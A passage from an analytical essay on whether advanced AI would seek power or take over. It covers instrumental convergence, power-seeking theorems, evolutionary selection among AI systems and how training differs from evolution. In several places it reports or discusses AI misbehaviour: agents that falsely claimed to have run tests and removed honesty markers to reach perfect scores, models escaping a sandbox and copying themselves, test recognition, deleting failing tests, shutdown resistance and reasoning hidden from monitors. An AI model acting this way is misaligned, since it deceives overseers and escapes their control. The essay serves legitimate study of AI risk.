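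But Bostrom acknowledges exceptions. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An AI with reliable expert advisers might similarly have little use for more intelligence of its own. If rivals already controlled the available resources, trying to acquire more might not be worthwhile.

Something can also be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help with many people's goals, but most people don't try to become billionaires because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI that only wanted to bring you milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk. Sharadin objects in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*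 that Bostrom also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the version of his argument that implies danger.

The amount of power an agent seeks matters too. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. For the danger to follow, an AI would have to find power so useful, and care so little about its effects, that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. Instrumental convergence therefore can't replace premise 3, because how far an agent will go for power depends on its other goals.

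### Counting the agents that keep their options open

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. To see the basic idea, suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to outcome A, and the right door leads to a room where the agent can choose between B and C. We don't know what the agent wants, so we give each outcome a value between 0 and 1, drawn independently from the same distribution.

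Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value. The agent should go left if its favourite is A, and right if its favourite is B or C. The right door is therefore best for two-thirds of agents, although none of them values keeping options open for its own sake. If the right door led to a choice among 99 outcomes, it would be best for 99% of agents.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general result by rearranging values instead of drawing them at random. Suppose an agent values A at 5, B at 3 and C at 1, so it goes left. There are six ways to assign those numbers to the outcomes, and four of them put the 5 behind the right door. The same is true of any three different numbers. The general theorem compares two options, where the larger offers a copy of everything the smaller offers, and possibly more, though the outcomes themselves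 may differ. Under certain conditions, whatever the starting values, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger option as favour the smaller one.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a given position as roughly the average value it could achieve from there across a range of possible goals. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 behind the left door and 2/3 behind the right, because the higher of two random values averages 2/3.

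Shutdown resembles the left door, because it usually leaves an agent with only one outcome. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze and dies if a ghost catches it. They ignore the game's normal scoring and consider every way of assigning rewards to its possible situations. For most of these, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should avoid dying immediately, because staying alive lets it reach many more situations. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) found that the tendency can be stronger than the original theorem guaranteed. In one small environment, avoiding shutdown was best for at least three-quarters of the rearrangements, rather than at least half.

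More power isn't always worth having, even in these models. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one route leads to three final destinations and another leads to only two of them. The first route gives more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3, but it is best for only a third of agents. The rest prefer one of the two destinations that both routes reach, and the first route takes longer to get there.

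### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to agents that always find the best possible strategy in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which they can observe. Their goals consist of rewards attached to those states. Real AI systems make mistakes and see only part of the world. Turner and colleagues expect similar tendencies in more realistic cases, but they say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

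The theorem is also about the share of possible goals, not the share of AI systems that people will build. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good goals. If training reliably produced one of the few goals that favour accepting shutdown, it wouldn't matter how many other goals favour avoiding it.

Thorstad argues that even the count of possible goals is less informative than it looks. Suppose we replace A, behind the left door, with ten harmless outcomes. In each, the agent stays permanently cut off from the world and counts a different breed of sheep. The left door now has ten outcomes and the right has two, so the left is best for about 83% of agents. If real agents would respond like this, designers could make them safe by adding enough breeds to count. If they wouldn't, because they would see that counting one breed is much like counting another, we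 can't predict what they will do from the number of outcomes.

A defender could answer that we should count only outcomes that differ in ways an agent is likely to care about. That is sensible, and the outside world surely contains more of those differences than a room for counting sheep. But we would then need to know something about the agent's goals, and the theorem seemed attractive because it appeared not to require that.

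### Do random agents seek power?

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and finds less convergence than Bostrom expected. If the agent chooses once between two actions and has no further decisions to make, it is equally likely to prefer either one. In the two-thirds result, the right door has an advantage only because the agent can choose between B and C after going through it. If a coin toss made that later choice instead, only half of agents would prefer the right door.

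Gallow finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later, and another towards keeping one's present desires. Given a further assumption about how desires are distributed, Gallow also finds a bias towards leaving less to chance. The best of several options usually has an extreme value, but a gamble seldom does, because its value averages outcomes the agent likes with outcomes it dislikes. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or greater intelligence. An agent that improves its own mind might even leave more to chance, because it can't know what it will choose once it is more intelligent.

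In many real situations, surviving and gaining money also leave an agent with more choices, since an agent that no longer exists has none and money makes more options available. Gallow accepts that this overlap can occur in particular decisions. The remaining disagreement is about which decisions a real AI would face, and reasoning about random desires can't settle that.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of Bostrom's claim. He treats power as the range of results an agent could bring about, including results that involve chance. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger position expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, almost every agent will choose it and will even accept a small risk to get it.

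The difficulty is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two kinds of influence:

- It can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance.
- It can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a 1/6 chance.

An agent that is easy to please might value three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. Ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected value of 1, compared with 5/6 for making one of the good outcomes more likely. An agent that is hard to please might value only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected value is 1/3 if it rules out one of the outcomes it doesn't value, and 1/2 if it makes its favourite more likely. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which option gives more power in a sense that predicts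 behaviour.

This problem matters less as an agent gets closer to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For every agent in his model, having that ability is at least as good as any other position. When an agent has many strong rivals, seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet life, so its behavior is harder to predict. The case for instrumental convergence therefore depends partly on premise 2, because an AI would have more reason to take control if its abilities gave it a good chance of succeeding.

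Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. They might reliably have goals that make them dislike taking power or use it well. But he notes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

### Does intelligence need a single goal?

In these models, an agent can rank every possible outcome on one scale. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that real intelligence works like this. An animal has many separate guides to action, including hunger, fear and the dislike of bitter tastes, and no part of it adds them up into a single score. The guides often conflict, so each keeps the others from driving the animal to extremes.

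Heylighen thinks an intelligent agent needs values like these to avoid the frame problem, which is that no agent can examine everything that might be relevant to a decision. With about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns, a chess game could follow 30⁶⁰ sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. In everyday life, the number of possibilities is unlimited. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and every living person. Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem by learning from human writing which steps are plausible, and that they absorb human values in the process, so a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

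Chess programs are a counterexample to part of this argument. They pursue a single goal without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, because they estimate which positions are promising. Heylighen answers that such shortcuts usually work only in one field. But a more general system could learn different shortcuts for different fields and use them for the same purpose, as a company uses the separate skills of its engineers and lawyers to pursue profit.

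An agent can also start gathering resources without knowing what obstacles it will face, just as people save money partly because they can't foresee what they will need it for. Having many competing values doesn't guarantee restraint either, since humans have them and still cleared much of the gorillas' forest. Human writing is a mixed source of values because novels and history books describe many murders and conquests.

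Heylighen's account gives a good reason to doubt that the goals of a system trained on human writing would resemble a random sample of all possible goals, which weakens any forecast based on counting possible goals. It doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about all possible agents and not only language models. Heylighen also makes an exception for AI agents that copy themselves and compete, because he thinks they could evolve values that conflict with ours.

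### The case of chess programs

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and programs that run on an ordinary phone can now beat any human. Chess programs have become no harder to switch off as they have improved. Sceptics about AI takeover see this as evidence that superior ability doesn't bring a desire for control. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who argue in different ways that people wrongly attribute human ambitions to machines. Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich trace the wish to dominate to natural selection, which chess programs never went through.

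The chess case refutes the idea that any system becomes ambitious once it is good enough at something. But it is a poor test of instrumental convergence, because a chess program can only choose chess moves. The program represents the board but not its own power switch, so it could not plan to protect the switch however well it played. Tegmark notes that winning at chess is a well-defined goal because the context is known and limited.

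Within the game, chess programs behave much as Bostrom would predict. The rules reward only the final result, but a strong program usually tries to win pieces, protect its king and keep its own pieces free to move, because these things help in most positions. It treats pieces as a means of winning, so it will sacrifice its queen if doing so leads to checkmate.

Sceptics could reply that this is a reason for optimism, because people can keep AI safe by giving it limited goals and a limited view of the world. That might work as long as people are content with narrow systems. But Tarsney expects them to build increasingly independent agents, because software that can carry out complex plans can replace human labour. Companies already sell agents that write code and operate computers. Such an agent can find out which machine it runs on and who can stop it, so its behaviour when a task conflicts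 with an order to shut down is a much better test than chess.

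## Does natural selection act on AI, and would it favour selfish systems?

Boudry and Friederich think that chess programs don't try to dominate anyone because natural selection never shaped them. Animals compete because the lineages that competed badly died out, and chess programs have no such history. If natural selection started to act on AI, this reason for reassurance would no longer apply. Premise 5, that what holds of organisms also holds of AI, would then have direct support, because the process that made animals ambitious would also be acting on machines.

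### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: variation, heredity and differential fitness, meaning that some variants leave more copies than others. Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development will meet all three. Systems will vary because companies, armies and private users want different things. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions, imitate their rivals and reuse designs and training data. Some systems also spread while others disappear, which Hendrycks compares with the history of web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once dominated the market, but people abandoned it as it failed on more and more websites. Its replacement uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

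The critics largely accept this part of the argument, but it establishes very little by itself. Web browsers also meet the conditions for natural selection, and nobody considers them a takeover risk.

### Why competition might favour selfish agents

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon become rare, since its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own.

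Suppose two companies use AI agents to run their businesses. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal, so its company may earn more and others may copy it. Or suppose one system is easy to switch off, while a company's payroll and power supply depend so heavily on another that nobody dares to switch it off. The second system is more likely to be running in ten years, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because less careful developers' systems would spread instead.

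Animals evolve to help one another mostly when they are relatives or can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AIs that surpass them at everything, since such AIs would not be our kin and would need little from us. AIs could also evolve much faster than humans, whose generations take decades, because software could go through thousands of versions in a day.

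The argument is weakest in its use of the word "selfish". Hendrycks says that an AI which automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, a supermarket's self-service checkout is selfish too. It is easy to show that competition favours selfishness in this mild sense, but that does not show that it favours agents that resist correction or seize power, which a catastrophe would require. The law-breaking agent comes closer to this, but fines, lawsuits and lost customers also affect which agents other companies copy, and they may outweigh the extra profit.

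### What would a model show?

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who warn of AI catastrophe had never produced a formal model of it. He wanted them to publish models that others could criticise and test against data, as epidemiologists and climate scientists do.

Hendrycks doesn't offer a model of that kind, but does rely on a piece of mathematics, the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In one common form it reads

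change in average z = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × d)] / average w,

where z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and d is how much those copies differ from it in the trait. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how closely having the trait goes with leaving more copies. The second term, E(w × d), is an average over the population and measures what happens to the trait during copying.

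Suppose half of all AI systems resist being switched off (z = 1) and half don't (z = 0). Resisters leave 1.2 copies each and the others leave 1, so the average is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.05. If copying is exact, the resisters' share rises by 0.05/1.1, from 50% to about 54.5%. Now suppose developers retrain the new copies and remove the trait from a fifth of the resisters' copies. The second term becomes 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.2) = −0.12, and the resisters' share falls to about 43.6%, even though resisters still leave more copies than the others.

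Biologists can often ignore the second term, because mutations don't usually push a trait in any particular direction. With AI it could be the larger of the two, so there is more than one kind of evolution to consider. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) covers Darwinian evolution in AI, Lamarckian evolution (in which systems pass on what they have acquired), and evolution that agents direct.

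The Price equation doesn't meet Cowen's demand, because it is true of every population, whatever happens. We can't use it to predict whether resisters would leave 1.2 copies or 0.2. That depends on what companies, customers and governments do, and evolutionary theory offers no special insight into their behaviour.

### Breeding is selection too

Lewontin's conditions hold for lapdogs as well as for wolves, since dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and differ in how many puppies they leave. Yet selection made dogs obedient, because for generations people killed aggressive ones or stopped them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich conclude that meeting the conditions doesn't show that selfishness will follow. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. But the forecast of ruthless AI depends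 on that difference, because it is blind selection that tends to make creatures ruthless.

Boudry and Friederich describe the difference using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces". Godfrey-Smith rates how Darwinian a population is on several scales, such as how accurate copying is, how smoothly small changes in design alter fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Bacteria competing in a dish are close to the textbook case. Aircraft designs are far from it, because engineers partly understand what makes a design work, borrow from competitors and sometimes start again from scratch, as AI developers also do. Boudry and Friederich think the most important scale is direction, meaning how far somebody with foresight chooses which variations arise and, above all, which survive.

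Borrowing between lineages may weaken natural selection, as they also argue, but it doesn't make evolution safer. Bacteria often become resistant to antibiotics by picking up genes from quite different bacteria, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out, and a language model might similarly work out what it needs to survive and find the code for it. A population that borrows in this way would be a less typical case of Darwinian evolution, but it would adapt faster.

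Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems such as GPT-4 and GPT-5 qualify easily, because companies decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw, rather than leaving them to compete and reproduce in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Breeders can also get traits they didn't choose. Before anyone understood genetics, breeding sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, and developers who don't understand how an AI system works internally are in a similar position.

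An AI that knew how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. That answer seems hasty, because natural selection only ever explains why a variant spreads, not why it first appears. A selfish tendency that arose by accident during training would be enough to start the process. Their better answer is that selfishness would have to build up over many generations of AI systems without the designers ever selecting against it effectively.

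### Do markets breed safe products?

Companies might prefer docile AI and still sell a less docile kind if it won them more customers. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can make technology safer. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety, airlines investigated accidents and regulators set standards. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

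This worked partly because a plane crash is obvious to everyone. Engineers can also list the main ways a reactor or an aircraft may fail, whereas a general-purpose AI could cause harm in ways that nobody has thought of. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this problem, and that AI systems are hard to understand from the inside, but see no reason why either should favour selfishness in particular. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, though it doesn't rule out that a competitive market could produce AI that is dangerous for some other reason.

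Boudry and Friederich concede that selection could make AI systems dangerously selfish if they began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Such systems would be like domestic animals that have gone feral, escaping and breeding without human control. Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would shape these systems for long, because a superintelligent system would rather design its successors than leave them to trial and error. But this is little reassurance for people, since the system would design them for its own purposes.

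### What does AI development select?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, reaches a similar view in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) by asking what selection acts on. In biology, it acts on whole organisms, and every organism alive today descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce. In AI development, it acts on the numbers inside a model, on designs, on training methods and on data. Developers keep whatever does well at the tasks they care about, and a system's survival doesn't itself count in its favour.

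Often there is no lasting individual to preserve. One product may use dozens of models for a single task and then stop using them. Copies of a system can pool what they learn and all receive the same update, so knowledge can persist without any particular copy lasting. Drexler says the normal result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. The argument that survival is useful for almost any goal applies only to systems that pursue lasting goals. *Instrumental succession* likewise warns against expecting AI, which was engineered, to behave like organisms, which evolved.

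But selection also acts on whole products. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that many users found warm and others found flattering, then brought it back for paying customers within days because so many people protested. Users' attachment kept the model available for longer without it needing a survival instinct, much as Hendrycks had suggested that a system could last by making people reluctant to turn it off. The decision was still OpenAI's, and it retired the model from its chatbot in February 2026.

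Drexler expects trouble from this kind of selection. Social media companies selected algorithms that kept people scrolling, and the algorithms caused harm by doing so. If people select AI systems that please them, those systems could weaken human judgement in the same way, even without goals of their own.

The essay's title is also stronger than its argument, which is that survival drives don't arise by default, so developers can avoid them. Language models can still act to preserve themselves or gain power when the context prompts it, because they learn from the writing of people who want to live and to gain power. Drexler adds that certain kinds of training, or economic pressure on AI systems, could lead to self-preserving behaviour. What counts as the default may change as companies build agents that work for longer without supervision.

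### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, contrasts two kinds of scenario. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment where nobody sets the criteria, and people gradually lose control. This distinction closely matches the one between domesticated and feral AI.

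Tierra, a simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray ran around 1990, shows what an ecosystem scenario can produce. Ray filled part of a computer's memory with small programs that copied themselves. Copying errors created variation, and when memory ran short the system deleted programs, generally the oldest or most faulty. Ray's original program was 80 instructions long. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Ray designed none of these behaviours, and a 45-instruction program is not intelligent in any ordinary sense. The programs were harmless because they could run only inside the simulation.

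By contrast, Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a recent system built from language models. The system's name comes from computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical, so the system tests its changes instead. It picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to modify it, tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it works. The best agent's score on a set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%.

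Müller and his co-authors think that systems like this are gradually moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (a version of which appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026), because people chose the tests that decide which agents have offspring. He is right about the tests, but breeders control only what they can measure. The developers found that some agents pretended to have run tests on their code. When the developers tried to reward honesty, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the pretence.

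Newer research may leave people with less control over the criteria for selecting AI systems, which would make the process less like selective breeding. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys systems in which the tasks and feedback change along with the agents, and describes a further step in which the rules of evolution change too.

The PNAS paper's most distinctive objection is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that gives people control over other species. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helped them escape human control. Boudry replies that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape, and again cites chess programs. But the objection doesn't depend on ability creating that desire, because ability could make an unwanted tendency harder to detect or stop, wherever it came from.

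Evolved systems can also be dangerous without much intelligence. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. It also summarises the paper's claim that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

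### A variant with a 10% advantage

A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose a variant AI makes 10% more copies per cycle than the ordinary kind, but checks catch and delete each of its copies with probability q. In every cycle, the ratio of variants to ordinary systems changes by a factor of

1.1(1 − q).

The variant spreads only if this is more than 1, which means that q must be below 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%.

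If nobody checks, the ratio of the variant to the rest of the population grows by 10% each cycle. A variant that starts at 1% of the population then reaches half in about 48 cycles, because the ratio has to grow from 1:99 to 1:1 and 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97. Catching 5% of the variant's copies each cycle delays this to about 104 cycles. Catching 20% makes the variant decline, with the ratio halving roughly every five and a half cycles.

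The length of a cycle depends on who controls copying. If a company releases a new version every three months, 48 cycles take 12 years, and the company can drop the variant at any point. The variant also keeps its 10% advantage only while people keep choosing it. If a program copies itself every hour on computers that nobody supervises, 48 cycles take two days, and checks are the only protection left.

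Now suppose the checks catch 20% of ordinary variants but catch a new variant only 5% of the time. The new variant would have no advantage without the checks, which favour it in the same way that antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. With the checks, it leaves about 19% more surviving copies per cycle than the ordinary variants do, and its numbers grow by 4.5% a cycle relative to theirs. Even if there were only one for every million ordinary systems at the start, it would make up half the population after about 314 cycles.

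The calculation also suggests that Müller and his co-authors overstate the problem when they warn that control of reproduction must be complete. In this example, checks that catch 15% of every variant would be enough. But the catch rate would have to stay above the threshold for each new variant, including any with an advantage above 10%.

### Who controls copying in 2026?

A short PNAS commentary in July 2026, based on Boudry's essay, argued that AI remains domesticated. The original paper had objected that nobody centrally controls open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and copy. The essay answers that dogs and crops never had a central breeding programme either. Thousands of people bred dogs for different purposes, which makes it less likely that all dogs would evolve in one dangerous direction. This is a good reason not to expect every AI to become selfish, but it is less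 reassuring about a single dangerous variant, because one careless or malicious user could release it and nobody could recall every copy.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 uses. A company that runs 1,000 independent tests has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it. Boudry accepts this risk in *What Does AI Want?* but notes that breeders judged animals by their behaviour and appearance for thousands of years. However, none of those animals could recognise a test and behave differently during it.

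Müller and colleagues cite two experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. In one, published in 2025, the systems did so without explicit instructions. In the other, from 2026, language models exploited weaknesses in other computers and copied themselves onto them. They acknowledge that these abilities didn't evolve, but the abilities would allow an ecosystem scenario to begin.

In a comment on Boudry's later essay, a reader describes how agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has disclosed the escape. It is evidence that developers can lose control of where their systems run, but not of natural selection, which would require copies that differ, persist and compete over many generations.

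Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart's observation that newer models score better on alignment tests, and calls this domestication working as it should. Scores would rise if models were becoming safer, but also if they were getting better at recognising tests. Experiments on what trained models pursue are therefore more informative than the scores alone.

As of late 2026, companies still choose which leading models to develop and release, so most AI evolution fits the breeder scenario. The other scenario has become easier to reach, because some systems now have the skills to copy themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to require controls on copying. The example suggests measuring how fast copies multiply without permission, how much they differ, and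 what share of them people can find.

### What if some systems go feral?

Boudry thinks self-replicating AI will probably escape at some point, by accident or because somebody releases it, and would then be hard to eradicate. But the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and well-behaved AI systems could help track down any that escape. Parasites also rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

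Parasites do sometimes wipe out their hosts. A 2019 assessment linked a fungal disease of amphibians to the presumed extinction of 90 species. Many parasites spare their hosts because they would die out without them. An AI that could run on machines maintained by other machines would not have that reason to spare humans. Boudry acknowledges that humans wiped out several large Ice Age mammals, but argues that those were dumb animals facing a uniquely intelligent species, whereas feral AI would face domesticated AI. That defence depends on keeping the domesticated AI both capable and loyal.

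A reader of the essay suggests another reason for hope, that AI could become feral but never truly wild. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherited traits that breeders selected. Escaped AI might similarly keep much of what it learned in training. How long that lasted would depend on whether being friendly made it copy itself less, and on how quickly it went through generations.

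Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so they disagree less in practice than their exchange suggests. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm done by forgoing a technology, as when countries rejected nuclear power and burned more fossil fuel.

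### Could humans and AI evolve into one individual?

In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that humans and AI could become parts of a single evolving unit, as an alternative to both competition and domestication. Separate organisms have combined in this way several times. Mitochondria, which supply energy to the cells of animals and plants, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. The cell and its mitochondria now reproduce together, so selection acts on them as a unit.

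*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes three ways in which AI might become part of human evolution. First, a large AI system that never reproduces could shape the conditions in which people live and have children, as language and cities already do. This would alter human evolution without creating a new individual. Second, AI systems that do reproduce could form partnerships with people. Third, parents could pass AI on to their children while raising them, so that families and their AI formed a joint lineage. If some combinations of people and AI left more descendants than others, and the children inherited the combination, natural selection would act on the human–AI unit as a whole.

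Rainey uses contagious cancers to show that a lineage's own products can become independent and harmful. Tasmanian devils, for example, suffer from one that started in the cells of a single animal and now spreads when devils bite each other.

Even a successful merger might not preserve what people value about being human. The parts of a new individual typically lose much of their independence. Human mitochondria, for example, retain only 37 genes of their own. Merging would also be slow, because selection on human–AI families would have to act over human generations of 25 years or more, while companies replace their AI systems every few months.

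## How does training an AI differ from evolution, and what goals do trained systems show?

Competition between products can decide which AI systems spread, but most of a system's behaviour comes from its training before release. Premise 5 therefore needs a second test. People who treat contraception as a warning about AI assume that training resembles natural selection closely enough to go wrong in the same way. Both processes keep whatever scores well, and neither requires anyone to write goals into the result. But they differ in ways that affect goals, and researchers can now run experiments on trained systems instead of relying on the analogy.

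### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Reflection AI's model Beam has about 501 billion, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Before training, the weights are random and the model's output is nonsense.

In pretraining, the first stage, a program gives the network the beginning of a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose the passage begins "She put the kettle on to make", the next word is "tea", and the network gives "tea" a probability of 2%. The program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have increased that probability. It then moves every weight slightly in that direction and goes on to the next passage. Beam's pretraining covered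 23.8 trillion tokens. Predicting that much human writing takes more than grammar. To continue a detective novel, for example, a network needs some grasp of who is lying to whom.

The result can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, including worked reasoning, and then use reinforcement learning. In this stage the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader, usually another program, scores the attempt. The grader might run tests on the repaired code or use a second model to evaluate it. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Beam made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, on about 10,500 chips. Lambert (2026) says in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that around a million task environments are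 now in use and that reinforcement learning on balance takes more computing power than pretraining.

The score, or reward, is a number that the training program uses to adjust the model's weights, not a treat that the model receives. A model can therefore become very good at earning high scores without representing scores at all, much as animals spread their genes without knowing they have any. But it might also learn what graders look for and aim at that.

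### Does training leave less room for unwanted goals?

Evolution could shape minds only through genes, whereas training changes the connections of the network that acts. Ancestral humans also had no concept of inclusive fitness, but a pretrained network already has workable concepts of honesty and consent. Both differences make unwanted goals less likely, but such goals are still possible because training responds only to what a model produces. A model that tells the truth because the user needs it gets the same score as one that tells the truth because graders check, so training does not favor either.

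Training can also correct far more in each step than evolution can. A mutation is a random change, and selection can only keep or discard it along with the rest of the animal. The training program calculates how to adjust every weight at once to improve the score. In a network with n weights, a small random change typically affects the score about 1/√n as much as the best change of the same size. For Beam, that fraction is roughly 1/700,000. This precision helps developers remove bad behaviour that shows up during training, but it is just as effective at teaching a model to exploit a mistake in the grader. Reinforcement learning is cruder than pretraining because a single score may have to cover thousands of actions. If a model writes good code for an hour and then deletes the one test it can't pass, a high score strengthens the whole sequence, including the deletion.

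People choose what to reward when they train an AI, whereas nobody chose what natural selection would favour. They can reward honesty, and they can change the criterion when they dislike the results. This makes unwanted goals less likely as long as the criterion is good. But training also allows a kind of failure that evolution didn't. A grader judges whether an attempt succeeded, and its judgement can be wrong, so a system can learn to produce only the appearance of success. Genes can't spread this way, because a gene spreads only by actually leaving copies.

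Developers can also test a model thousands of times, examine its internal workings, retrain it or go back to an earlier version. Evolution had no comparable way to correct faults deliberately. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents searched for ways to retrain models that showed one of ten known faults, such as deception or flattery. The best methods reduced all ten, and the improvement held on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, public tests could already measure these faults, and developers can't retrain away a fault they haven't noticed.

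Signs of trouble may be getting harder to notice. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check it for such signs. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team responds by studying the activity inside the network, but it now aims to catch and explain particular misbehaviour rather than to understand models completely.

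Developers sometimes say that they grow models rather than design them, because they choose the training tasks but not the 500 billion numbers that training produces. According to AInauten's summary of *An Alien Mind*, a September 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, he argues that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. He expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until companies agree on safety standards, and wants outside auditors or governments to enforce such commitments.

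The last difference is that a language model, unlike evolution, starts with an enormous record of what people value, regret and forbid. This makes a wholly arbitrary goal, such as counting grains of sand, less likely than it would be in a mind built from nothing. But the record also contains swindlers, tyrants and many fictional machines that turn on their makers, which makes familiar vices more likely.

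Together, these differences weaken the inference from contraception. They give developers more control than evolution had over what a mind pursues, but much of that control depends on graders that reward the right thing and tests that reveal what a model has learned.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

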